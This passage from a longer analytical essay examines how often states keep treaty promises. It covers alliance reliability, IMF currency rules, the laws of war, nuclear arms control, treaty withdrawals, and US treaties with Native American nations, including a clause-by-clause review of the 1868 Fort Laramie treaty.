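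Selection could in principle explain the entire drop from 61 to 14 percent. If 61 percent of alliances were reliable in both periods and there was no selection before 1945, this explanation would require attackers after 1945 to have tested about 4 percent of the reliable alliances and 42 percent of the unreliable ones. That is extreme targeting, but nuclear weapons make some of it believable, because an attack on a close ally of the United States or the Soviet Union risked far more than an attack on a member of the Arab League.

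The argument also depends on attackers paying attention to alliances, which scholars dispute. Storm cites Leeds and Jesse Johnson, who argue that credible alliances raise the likely cost of an attack and lower its chance of success. They were responding to Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers, who had questioned whether alliances deter attacks. If alliances hardly influence attackers, Smith's effect must be small, and most alliances went untested because nobody wanted to attack their members.

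### Dangerous neighborhoods and reliable democracies

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, look at the region around an alliance rather than at how an attacker judges it. In their account, a hostile region makes states more likely to need their allies and makes those allies more likely to fail them. States in peaceful regions seldom call on their allies, who therefore have few chances to break a promise.

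According to Smith, many untested alliances went untested because they were reliable. But if Nieman and Gibler are right, these alliances may look reliable only because war never tested them, and they might do no better than tested alliances if danger arrived.

Nieman and Gibler apply the argument to a long dispute over whether democracies make better allies. Leeds found that democracies broke fewer promises in war, and Leeds and Savun found that their alliances were less likely to end because a member violated them. But democracies are concentrated in peaceful regions, especially Western Europe. Nieman and Gibler think peace itself helps produce democracies, since a state without a threatening neighbor can spend less on its army and has less reason to concentrate power.

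A draft of 2019, also by Gibler and Nieman, used data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001 and modeled type of government and political environment together. An earlier paper, *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, by Gibler and Nieman, calls the method a split-population logistic model. In general, such a model treats the cases as a mixture of two groups, one in which the outcome can occur and one in which it practically cannot, and estimates two things at once:

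probability of violation = probability of being at risk × probability of violation if at risk

An ordinary logit model, like the one Leeds used, has no separate term for being at risk, so the effect it estimates for a state's institutions can actually come from the state's location.

Suppose that democracies and autocracies each have 100 alliances, and that 20 of the democracies' alliances and 60 of the autocracies' are in dangerous regions. Both groups break 30 percent of their alliances in dangerous regions and none elsewhere. Democracies will have broken 6 alliances and autocracies 18, so autocracies will seem three times as likely to break an alliance, though both behave the same way under threat.

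The apparent advantage of democracies disappeared once Gibler and Nieman took the security environment into account. Alliances used for deterrence or formed during conflict were particularly unreliable. Reliable alliances were concentrated in places that were already peaceful, where members were unlikely to need them.

One objection is that democracy may itself make a region more peaceful, in which case adjusting for peace removes part of democracy's effect. Nieman and Gibler's answer depends on peace coming before democracy, which seems plausible for Western Europe after 1945 but less clearly so elsewhere. Their data also record how alliances ended, so they can miss cases in which an ally failed its partner in war but the alliance survived.

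Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) looked at whether allies intervened, rather than how long alliances lasted or how many a state had, and concluded that democracies are less reliable than other states. Part of the disagreement may come from what democracies promise. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) studied treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require only consultation. Their defense pacts were also more likely to limit the circumstances in which members had to fight. A democracy that stays out of its ally's war may therefore have had no obligation to fight, but a count of interventions makes it look unreliable.

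### Promises that governments avoid or end

The careful wording that Chiba and colleagues describe creates the opposite bias from the one Smith describes. They argue that voters can punish a democratic leader both for breaking an alliance and for fighting an unpopular war, so a leader who foresees that choice has reason to promise less. Thirty-two percent of alliances that call for coordination against an adversary promise only consultation, and 45 percent of defense pacts apply only in specified circumstances.

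In 1912, Britain and France agreed to consult if either expected an attack. Their military staffs had planned for joint action, but the agreement stated that neither country had committed itself to fight. Britain fought in 1914, though staying out would not have violated the agreement. The usual reliability rate excludes consultation pacts, so it does not count this agreement as kept or broken.

If governments promise only what they already expect to do, a high rate of compliance shows that they predict their own behavior well, not that treaties make them act against their interests. Chiba and colleagues add that governments with the most to lose from a violation are the most selective about what they sign. A weak state might reasonably trust a firm promise from such a government but would struggle to get one.

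Governments can also end an alliance before an attack tests it, as the United States did with Taiwan. In the example of 100 alliances, suppose that four of the ten unreliable ones end this way. If attackers then strike half of the remaining six, allies keep 4.5 of the 7.5 promises tested, or 60 percent instead of 47. The rate rises even though the allies are no more faithful, because the four weak states that lost their protection are not counted as cases of broken promises.

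Counts of how alliances end include some alliances that war never tested. Leeds and Savun found that 40 percent of the endings they recorded were due to violation, while Leeds found that a quarter of wartime commitments were broken. But the two figures cover different years, and the 40 percent leaves out alliances that had not ended by 2001.

### Measures that do not need a war

The political scientist Kurt Gaubatz measured commitment by how long alliances last and found that those between democracies last longer. Every alliance has a duration, so this measure does not depend on wars. But an alliance may last because nothing has strained it, so Nieman and Gibler's argument about peaceful regions applies fully to Gaubatz's measure.

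Kuo, whose work Storm reviews, proposed measuring an alliance's internal cohesion, which can be done without a war. Kuo found that alliances untested by war tend to have more democratic members, who trade significantly more with one another. Scholars usually associate both traits with less conflict. This finding fits Smith's view if attackers avoid close-knit alliances, and it fits Nieman and Gibler's view if democracy and trade grow where there are few attackers.

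Cohesion in peacetime is also an indirect sign of what allies would do in war. In 1956 the United States pressed Britain and France to give up their invasion of Egypt, a low point for cohesion within NATO, but it might still have defended either of them against a Soviet attack. To learn how well cohesion predicts loyalty in war, scholars would have to compare it with what allies did when war tested them, and those are the unrepresentative cases that the measure was meant to avoid.

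Storm would count successful deterrence as a form of reliability. This credits the alliances that work best, but it requires deciding which untested alliances deterred an attack and which never faced an enemy that wanted to attack. Counting all the untested alliances as reliable would produce the 84 percent in the table, but that figure is not a measurement of reliability.

### Which way the error runs

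The wartime rates probably understate how often the typical alliance in force would be honored if tested. Leeds's result for original targets, Kuo's comparison and the scarcity of major powers among the postwar cases all suggest this. The error is probably modest before 1945 and larger afterward. If attackers were three times as likely to test an unreliable alliance as a reliable one, a measured rate of 14 percent would correspond to a true rate of 33 percent, and a measured rate of two thirds to 86 percent. No one has measured that ratio, so the adjusted figures are only illustrations.

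The upward correction to the wartime rates should be small for a state in a dangerous region, because its situation resembles that of states whose allies were tested by war. Such a state should also allow for the chance that its protector will leave the alliance before an attack, which none of those rates include.

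## Compliance with treaties other than alliances

War tests few alliances, but many other treaties apply every day, so scholars can check each year whether a state has kept a promise not to restrict foreign payments or not to build a certain missile. As with alliances, though, governments tend to join the treaties they expect to keep.

### Why a high rate may mean little

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to obey the treaties they sign. In their view, a state usually falls short because the wording is unclear, it lacks the money or officials to carry the treaty out, or conditions have changed since signing. They therefore recommended that other members clarify the rules, share information and offer help, and thought sanctions would seldom be needed. Political scientists call this the managerial view.

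In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed with the managerial school that compliance was generally high but thought it had drawn the wrong lesson. They argued that a high rate often means that states wrote a treaty requiring little more than they would have done without it.

Suppose ten states with equal fishing fleets already plan to reduce their catch, one by 1 percent, another by 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent. A treaty that requires a 1 percent cut would have perfect compliance, but the average cut would be 5.5 percent with or without it. A treaty that requires a 20 percent cut might persuade only the five most willing states, while the others cut what they had planned. Its compliance rate would be 50 percent, but the average cut would rise to 11.5 percent.

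States also gain more by breaking a demanding treaty. If breaking an easy treaty saves a state 1 unit and the treaty is worth 2 units a year to it, the other members can deter a breach by threatening to suspend the treaty for a year. If breaking a strict treaty saves 30 units and the treaty is worth 10 a year, they have to threaten a suspension of more than three years. Undemanding treaties can therefore have good compliance records with almost no enforcement, but those records do not show that states would comply with a stricter treaty under equally weak enforcement. Powerful states usually have more say than weak ones over a treaty's terms, so a powerful state's good record may partly reflect easier terms.

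### Currency rules

Article VIII of the agreement that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. An importer who owes money abroad, for example, must be able to obtain the foreign currency to pay. New members can postpone this duty for as long as they like, but they cannot withdraw their acceptance once they have given it. The IMF rarely punishes violations.

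In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) examined up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF agreement kept payments free of restrictions in 1,004 of 1,354 country-years, or 74 percent, compared with 24 percent for states that had not accepted it. The 74 percent is almost the same as the rate Leeds and colleagues found for alliances before 1945, but it includes many years in which keeping the rule took no effort. It may also understate compliance, because the IMF's board can approve temporary restrictions and Simmons did not separate these from illegal ones.

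Simmons then compared states in similar economic conditions. A state that had not accepted the rule had an estimated 87 percent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 percent for an otherwise identical state that had. The gap was widest, at 27 percentage points, two years after a state lifted its last restrictions, and had almost vanished after six years. Simmons attributed the effect to governments' concern for their reputations, because breaking a public promise may scare off investors and traders. States with a strong rule of law at home complied more often, but democracy made no clear difference.

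Simmons's list of violations by country allows a rough check of whether powerful states complied less, which she did not test. The United States and Germany had no violations, while Britain imposed restrictions in five years, France in four and Japan in three. Together these five large economies broke the rule in about 8 percent of their country-years, compared with 26 percent for all states that had accepted it. This is weak evidence about power, because rich states seldom run out of foreign currency. The American record also covers only this one rule. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold, which put it at odds with the IMF's rules on exchange rates.

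In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Jana von Stein (2005) questioned whether the treaty had caused the difference at all. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The two groups differ from the start, so a later difference in their health does not show what the drug did. The IMF made the problem worse by encouraging members to remove their restrictions before it urged them to accept Article VIII. Among states that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they did so.

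Von Stein used a model with three equations: one for whether a state accepts the rule, one for whether states that have accepted it restrict payments, and one for whether the others do. The model allows for unmeasured influences, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, that might lead a government both to accept the rule and to follow it. She found that acceptance made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a state lifted them and had almost no effect after that. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method attributes to the treaty.

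In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may lift its restrictions early because it plans to commit and wants to be sure it can comply. They also argued that von Stein's estimates are unreliable because one variable in the model predicted acceptance almost perfectly. When they reran the model, allowing for selection on unmeasured traits reduced the first-year effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points. Most of the remaining difference from the 2000 result came from other modeling choices, especially how each model handled the time since the last restriction.

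Simmons and Hopkins then matched states that had accepted the rule with similar states that had not, and found effects close to the original estimates. But matching balances only the conditions that scholars can measure, so it does not settle von Stein's doubt about unmeasured ones. If treaties mainly screen for states already inclined to comply, a government's signature is still good evidence of how it will behave while its aims and circumstances stay the same, but it offers little protection once they change.

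### Conduct in war

The laws of war protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded, and ban weapons such as poison gas. A state can seldom appeal to a court during a war, so enforcement depends largely on its own ability to retaliate. James Morrow studied how well states obeyed these laws in the wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991.

Morrow and his assistants took each pair of enemies and coded how each side treated the other on nine subjects. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he reported 947 cases with usable evidence:

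| Level of compliance | What it means | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | Only minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 32% |
| Low | Frequent major violations, but some regard for the rule | 21% |
| None | Major violations so common that the rule had no force | 6% |

The compliance rate is therefore 41 percent if any violation counts as failure and 73 percent if high compliance counts as success. Neither figure strictly measures compliance with treaties in force, because Morrow judged all the wars by the most recent treaties, even those fought before the treaties existed. He also included states that had not ratified them, and aerial bombing, for which he found no treaty in force.

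Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. The two sides had the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 comparisons and differed by more than one level in only 76. Morrow concluded that treaties are enforced largely through reciprocity, the practice of answering like with like. Reciprocity worked best when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, which made their responses to each other's conduct 28 to 162 percent stronger than in other cases.

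According to Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it even if the other side had not ratified, while ratification by one side alone made no difference to how other states behaved. In the 2009 manuscript, democracies that had not ratified had the worst compliance record, partly because of their bombing campaigns. This fits poorly with the idea that democracies obey the laws of war out of moral restraint, whether or not they are legally bound.

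Compliance depended more on the subject of the rule than on anything else Morrow measured. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. A soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. A government that intends to comply may still fail because it doesn't control the people who act for it.

Unlike Simmons, Morrow measured relative power. He expected that it might either raise or lower compliance, because a much stronger state can win without breaking the rules but also has less to fear from retaliation. When the states had not both ratified the treaty, compliance fell somewhat as the violator grew stronger, but this tendency practically disappeared when both had ratified. Overall, he found that relative power had no substantial effect compared with the subject of the rule or the other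 side's conduct.

That average hides cases in which one side could not retaliate. During the Korean War, United Nations forces bombed North Korean cities extensively, and North Korea could not do the same. North Korea's conduct in the air was much better than Morrow's model predicted, and the United Nations forces' conduct was much worse. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a comment on Morrow's later book, the law professor Eric Posner points out that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage even if it expects its enemy to do the same. A state with a far stronger air force can gain from a war without limits on bombing.

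A weak side may also retaliate against whoever is within reach. Japan could not bomb American cities in 1945, but a 1942 law let it execute captured airmen for raids on Japan. On August 15, after the emperor announced the surrender, Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded 17 American prisoners.

### Nuclear arms control

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina criticized this arrangement as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

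The weaker members' record looks good. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years. No state built nuclear weapons while the treaty and its inspections applied to it. But most members never wanted such weapons, so their compliance may not show that the treaty restrained them, which is the problem von Stein raised.

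*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, uses data from 1970 to 2000 and a statistical method that accounts for states' reasons for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After accounting for these reasons, it finds that states that ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that inspections make cheating harder to hide and that domestic politics also helps hold governments to the treaty.

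Other scholars have reached different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, whose findings vary. Few states have ever tried to build a nuclear bomb, so reclassifying one or two of them can change an estimate considerably.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's test also provides little evidence about whether powerful states keep promises to weaker ones. The five nuclear powers already had their weapons, so the study is about the other members' duty not to acquire them. The nuclear powers must negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline or limit on their weapons and provides no inspectors to check their progress. Stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. Governments disagree about whether that breaches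 the treaty.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory and join the NPT. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia's promise had to be kept year after year, long after Ukraine had given up weapons it could not easily get back.

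Treaties between nuclear powers of roughly equal strength have fared badly since 2000, though most of them ended without an admitted breach:

| Agreement | Main content | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limits on missile defenses | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it |
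| Treaty on Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |
| New START (2010) | Limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The United States says it broke none of these treaties, but it left three of them. When it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its partner, Russia, was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1972. That resembles the pattern Leeds found in alliances, but it is only one case, and the American government said it left because of other states' missile programs.

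### Whether treaties achieve their purposes

A broader test is whether treaties achieve their goals. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022) and statistically combined the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, conduct in war, the sea and security mostly did not.

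Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that Hoffman and colleagues found could improve results in these weaker fields. This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom against the managerial view, at least for treaties that ask for real change. But states may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, so the finding does not show that adding penalties to any treaty would make it work. The review also covers a tiny share of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

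Hoffman and colleagues compared fields and kinds of treaty rather than strong and weak members. Enforcement could widen the difference in compliance between strong and weak members, because a penalty that hurts a small economy may barely affect a large one. Trade rulings provide better evidence of that effect.

The review's result for finance does not settle the argument over Article VIII either. Its combined estimate included only studies that met stricter standards, but it still depended on how well each study separated the effect of joining a treaty from the reasons for joining.

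### Leaving instead of breaking

A government can lawfully withdraw from a treaty and deprive its partners of the benefits without lowering its compliance rate, as the end of the Taiwan treaty showed. Such withdrawals are rare relative to the number of treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 from some 5,400 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations. Disagreement with other members and the earlier departure of other states helped to explain these withdrawals, but rising nationalism did not.

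The United States has recently been withdrawing from treaties and international bodies more often than usual. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change and the World Health Organization (WHO), and both took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered American agencies to leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved. A separate withdrawal from UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, takes effect at the end of 2026.

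Two of these cases show that a state's lawful exit from a treaty may have little to do with how much the treaty requires of it. The Paris Agreement requires members to set their own climate targets but not to meet them, so the United States could have stayed and missed its target without breaking any rule. The United States met only part of the conditions for leaving the WHO. When it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current year. The United States observed the notice period but left with dues unpaid.

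Small states also leave treaties. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines because they feared Russia. Leaving removed a limit on their own defense, whereas a large state that leaves an organization may take away much of the organization's budget.

Averell Schmidt, a political scientist, found in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a multilateral treaty reduces later cooperation between the state that leaves and the members that remain. Withdrawal harms the relationship between these states, so even a lawful exit can hurt the government that leaves. It is uncertain how much this restrains the strongest states, because smaller partners may keep signing agreements with a country whose market or protection they need.

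## United States treaties with Native American nations

Native American nations had even less choice than small countries about dealing with a stronger partner that had broken its promises. Between 1778 and 1868 they signed hundreds of treaties with the United States, many to replace earlier ones that it had not kept. Studies of alliances leave these treaties out, so the evidence consists of treaty texts, court cases and the land the nations lost.

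### How many treaties there were

The usual figure for ratified treaties is 374, the last number in the National Archives' *American Indian Treaties* catalog. But numbers 1 to 7 date from 1722 to 1768, before the United States existed. That leaves 367, the count in the National Library of Medicine's timeline entry *1868*. American Indian magazine's *1871* gives about 368, perhaps because the catalog also has a treaty numbered 19A. An ABC-CLIO reference work says the Senate ratified all 374, but the Senate cannot have ratified the seven colonial treaties.

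Only 22 of the 367 treaties date from before 1800, while 80 date from the 1830s, when the government was moving the eastern nations across the Mississippi. The entries vary greatly in scope. In 1836 the Potawatomi signed nine treaties, most of them band by band. The treaty signed at Fort Laramie in 1868 is one entry but covers ten groups of Sioux as well as the Arapaho. A count by treaty would therefore give the Potawatomi cessions of 1836 nine times as much weight as the loss of the Black Hills.

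The legal standing of the Native nations fell during these years. Until about 1832, according to the National Archives' *American Indian Treaties* pages, the United States dealt with them as sovereign nations, and its own citizens needed a passport to cross their land. After that it treated them as "domestic, dependent" tribes, though it still made treaties with them. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 because the House of Representatives had grown tired of funding treaties that only the Senate had approved. A clause in that year's appropriations act declared that the United States would no longer recognize any tribe as an independent nation. According to Felix Cohen's handbook of federal Indian law, treaties already in force kept their legal effect. The government continued to negotiate with tribes but submitted the agreements to both houses as ordinary legislation. ABC-CLIO counts 97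 such agreements from 1870 to 1904.

Some treaties never took effect. In 1851 and 1852 federal agents signed 18 treaties with nations in California that would have reserved about 8.5 million acres. The Southern Sierra Miwuk Nation's *Native American People Treaties, Ratified and Unratified* reproduces the one made with the Diegueño in January 1852. The Senate rejected all 18 in a secret session that July and kept the texts from the public until 1905. Meanwhile settlers took the land. In 1944 a federal court awarded California's Indians about $17 million for the loss, then subtracted about $12 million that the government had spent on them. A compliance rate would leave out this episode, because the unratified treaties never bound the United States.

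### How the terms grew harsher

The political scientist Arthur Spirling asked whether the 1871 reform changed what Native nations could obtain, or whether the terms depended on the two sides' relative power. His *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) covers almost 600 documents signed between 1784 and 1911, including agreements made after 1871 and treaties the Senate never ratified.

Spirling first converted the texts into a form a computer could read. He then measured how similar each pair was by breaking every text into overlapping runs of five characters and comparing how often each run occurred in both. If K(A, B) is the number of times a run appears in text A multiplied by the number of times it appears in text B, added up over all the runs, the similarity is

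similarity = K(A, B) / √(K(A, A) × K(B, B))

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no run in common score 0. If runs were only three characters long, for example, "cede" would contain *ced* and *ede*, and "ceded" would contain those two and *ded*. The words share two runs, so their similarity would be 2 / √(2 × 3), or 0.82. Because runs can cross from one word into the next, the method keeps some information about word order, which a simple word count would lose.

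Spirling then used a computer to find the single line along which the texts differed most and to give each treaty a position on it. He interpreted the line himself, using the words typical of each end and treaties whose character historians already knew. He called the measure harshness because the treaties ranged from mild ones at one end to ones that took land and resources from the Native side at the other.

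If the reform mattered more than power, the average treaty should have changed mainly after 1871. Spirling (2014) explains in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* that it hardly changed then. The decisive change came in the 1820s, when the United States was growing stronger and many Native nations weaker. An encyclopedia of the Great Plains from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes the same change. Before 1812, the colonizing powers made treaties partly because they could not defeat the Native nations. Afterward, settlers outnumbered Native people, and treaties became a means of acquiring land.

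The timing does not prove that power caused the harsher terms, because demand for cotton land also boomed in the 1820s. But a change in who negotiated is an unlikely explanation, since the president and the Senate made treaties both before and after that decade.

A treaty's harshness describes its terms, not whether the parties kept them. The United States could fully comply with a harsh treaty by taking the land and paying the small sum it had promised, or it could break a mild one. As with other treaties, terms that favor the strong state may improve its record of compliance.

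The government also used new treaties to escape old ones. In earlier treaties it had guaranteed the Cherokee their remaining land in the Southeast. In December 1835 a small faction of the Cherokee signed a treaty at New Echota, Georgia, that gave up all of that land. Most of the nation had never agreed to it, and the principal chief, John Ross, protested, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 the army forced the Cherokee west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died. Whether the United States broke its earlier guarantees or changed them by consent depends on whether one accepts New Echota as valid.

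### Counting the promises in one treaty

No scholar appears to have published a count of how many promises in these treaties the United States kept. Oklahoma State University's *Key Provisions*, an index arranged by treaty, would help a researcher list the promises. The researcher would then have to establish when each fell due and search appropriations, army orders and agency records for what happened. The 1868 Fort Laramie treaty, reproduced in full in Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Sioux*, shows how such a count could work.

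The Sioux made the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie from a position of unusual strength, after fighting the army in 1866 and 1867 over its posts and the settlers crossing their land. The United States set aside a large reservation for them, including the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota. The treaty is a clear example of the commitment problem, since nothing would hold the United States to these terms once it could overpower the Sioux.

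The Supreme Court described what followed in its 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, which Justia reproduces. In the summer of 1874, an army expedition under George Custer confirmed that there was gold in the Black Hills. For a time the army tried to keep prospectors out, as the treaty required. In 1875 a federal commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, but their leaders wanted at least $70 million. That November, President Ulysses Grant secretly decided that the army should stop resisting the miners.

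In December 1875 the government ordered Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the 1868 treaty allowed, to return by January 31 or be treated as enemies, but winter made that impossible. The army then went to war. Although the Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, many surrendered afterward and lost their horses and weapons. They now depended on government food, and in August Congress refused to pay for more unless they gave up the Black Hills. A new commission arrived with a treaty already written. The 1868 treaty required three quarters of the adult men to sign any sale of reservation land, but only about 10 percent signed the new treaty. Congress enacted its terms anyway in February 1877.

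| Article | Promise by the United States | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the peace | Broken | The army attacked the Sioux in 1876 |
| 1 | Punish outsiders who harm the Sioux and compensate victims | Partly kept | Little used for over a century; a court awarded about $590,000 under it in 2009 |
| 2 | Reserve the land for the Sioux | Broken | Congress took the Black Hills in 1877 |
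| 2 | Keep unauthorized people out | Broken | The army stopped doing so in November 1875 |
| 4 | Build an agency with a school and a sawmill | Partly kept | From 1868 the government built several agencies, not one near the center |
| 7 | Provide a school and teacher for every 30 pupils | Partly kept | Schools opened slowly; Congress renewed the promise for 20 years in 1889 |
| 10 | Supply clothing and other goods for 30 years | Partly kept | Congress voted money each year but in 1876 withheld it from bands at war |
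| 10 | Supply food for four years | Kept | Congress went on paying after 1872 |
| 11 | Allow hunting outside the reservation | Broken | The government ordered the hunters in from December 1875 and ended the right in 1877 |
| 12 | Take no land without three quarters of the men | Broken | About 10 percent signed in 1876 |
| 13 | Provide a doctor, teachers and craftsmen | Partly kept | Staff came, but services often fell short |
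| 16 | Abandon the forts in the Powder River country | Kept | The army left in the summer of 1868 |
| 16 | Keep settlers out of that country | Broken | Congress ended the promise in 1877 |

Of the promises on this list, 2 were kept, 5 were partly kept and 6 were broken. The compliance rate is 15 percent if only full performance counts, 35 percent if partial performance earns half a point, and 54 percent if partial performance counts as full. Several verdicts rest on thin evidence, especially those on schools and staff, where only the agencies' records could show how much the Sioux received. The list also omits minor promises, such as $500 a year in prizes for the best farmers, and a promise to add farmland if the reservation proved to have too little.

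It is arguable whether the United States broke even its promise of food. The Supreme Court treated the promise as having expired in 1872, four years after the signing. But Article 10 promised each person food for four years after settling on the reservation, so a family that settled in 1873 could have claimed food until 1877. In that case, the refusal of August 1876 was a breach. Custer's expedition looks like a trespass but may have been allowed, because Article 2 let officers and agents of the government enter to carry out duties required by law.

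The compliance rate also depends on the period counted. Each calendar year in which the promise to reserve the Black Hills applied could be a separate case, as in Simmons's study of currency rules. From ratification in 1869 until Congress ended the promise in February 1877, the United States kept it in seven of eight years, or 88 percent. If the promise is treated as binding until 1980, when the Supreme Court ordered compensation, the rate is 7 of 112 years, or 6 percent. The first method gives a state a higher rate if it openly ends a promise soon after breaking it.

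A full study would also have to decide at least which version of a treaty counts and how to treat violations by the Native side. In an earlier treaty signed at Fort Laramie, in 1851, the government offered the Plains nations goods worth $50,000 a year for 50 years. The Wyoming Almanac's *Three Important 19th Century Treaties* reports that the Senate later cut the period to ten years on its own. Ten years of deliveries would fulfill the Senate's version but only a fifth of what the nations had signed. As for Native violations, Sioux warriors also attacked travelers after 1868, although some belonged to bands that had never accepted the 1868 treaty.

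A study could also separate cases where a government could not keep a treaty from cases where it would not, which the managerial view of treaties treats as very different. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted Americans from treaty land in the 1780s, but more arrived. The government had too few soldiers then to keep its word. It had enough by 1875, but Grant ordered them to stop keeping trespassers out.

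### What the awards and the lost land measure

Without a count of how many of these treaties the United States kept, writers often turn to the compensation it later paid. Before 1946, Native nations could sue over a broken treaty only if Congress passed a special act allowing it. The Sioux obtained one in 1920, sued in 1923 and lost in 1942. In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear claims that had arisen by then. When it closed in 1978, the Commission had completed 546 cases and awarded about $818 million, or roughly $1.5 million per case, including those it dismissed.

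These totals are a poor measure of breaches. Nations had only five years to file, and groups that the government did not recognize as tribes generally could not bring claims. The Commission could also award money for land taken without a treaty, for unfair prices and for dealings that were not "fair and honorable", so a successful claim did not necessarily involve a broken promise. Jones, a historian, analyzed the text of the Commission's decisions by computer and found that the typical land case was mainly about liability and valuation.

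The amounts awarded are an even poorer measure of the harm. The Indian Claims Commission awarded money, never land, and usually valued the land at the date it was lost, without adding interest. A nation that lost land worth $1 an acre in 1850 and won its case in 1960 would receive $1 an acre. With simple interest at 5 percent a year, it would have received $6.50. The government could also ask to deduct the value of goods and services it had given the nation. In a later Sioux case, which Midpage reproduces, a federal court reviewed about 117 years of dealings, called the government's conduct "egregious and unfair" and refused to allow such deductions.

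Data on land show more fully what Native nations lost, but they do not measure treaty breaches. *Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (Justin Farrell and colleagues, 2021) compares the historical lands of Native nations in what is now the contiguous United States with the lands they hold today, and finds a reduction of 98.9 percent. About 42 percent of the nations in the data have no federally or state-recognized land today. Those that have land hold on average 2.6 percent of their former area, and they moved an average of 239 kilometers. Their present land is also hotter and drier than their historical land.

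The 98.9 percent figure for land loss includes land that the nations sold in treaties the United States then kept, and land the United States took without a treaty, so it does not measure how often treaties were broken or show which party broke which terms. It does show how little protection treaties gave over two centuries, which matters more to a weaker party than the number of clauses honored.

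Land losses after 1887 are a better measure of broken promises than earlier losses, because by then much of the remaining land was in reservations that the United States had guaranteed by treaty or agreement. The General Allotment Act of that year let the government divide reservations into family farms, usually of 160 acres, and sell what it considered surplus. Native land fell by about 65 percent, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Some nations had consented to the division and some individual owners sold their farms, so the acreage lost is still not an exact measure of broken promises.

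### What the courts decided

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the division of his people's reservation. An 1867 treaty required the consent of three quarters of the adult men to give up any of that land. In 1892 federal negotiators obtained an agreement to open the reservation to settlers, but the Interior Department later reported that too few men had signed. Congress approved it anyway in 1900. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation by passing a law, and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith.

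The ruling allowed Congress to revoke such promises under American law. Congress has the same power over treaties with foreign countries, but a foreign country can retaliate or appeal to other governments. Native nations, living under American law, could do neither to much effect.

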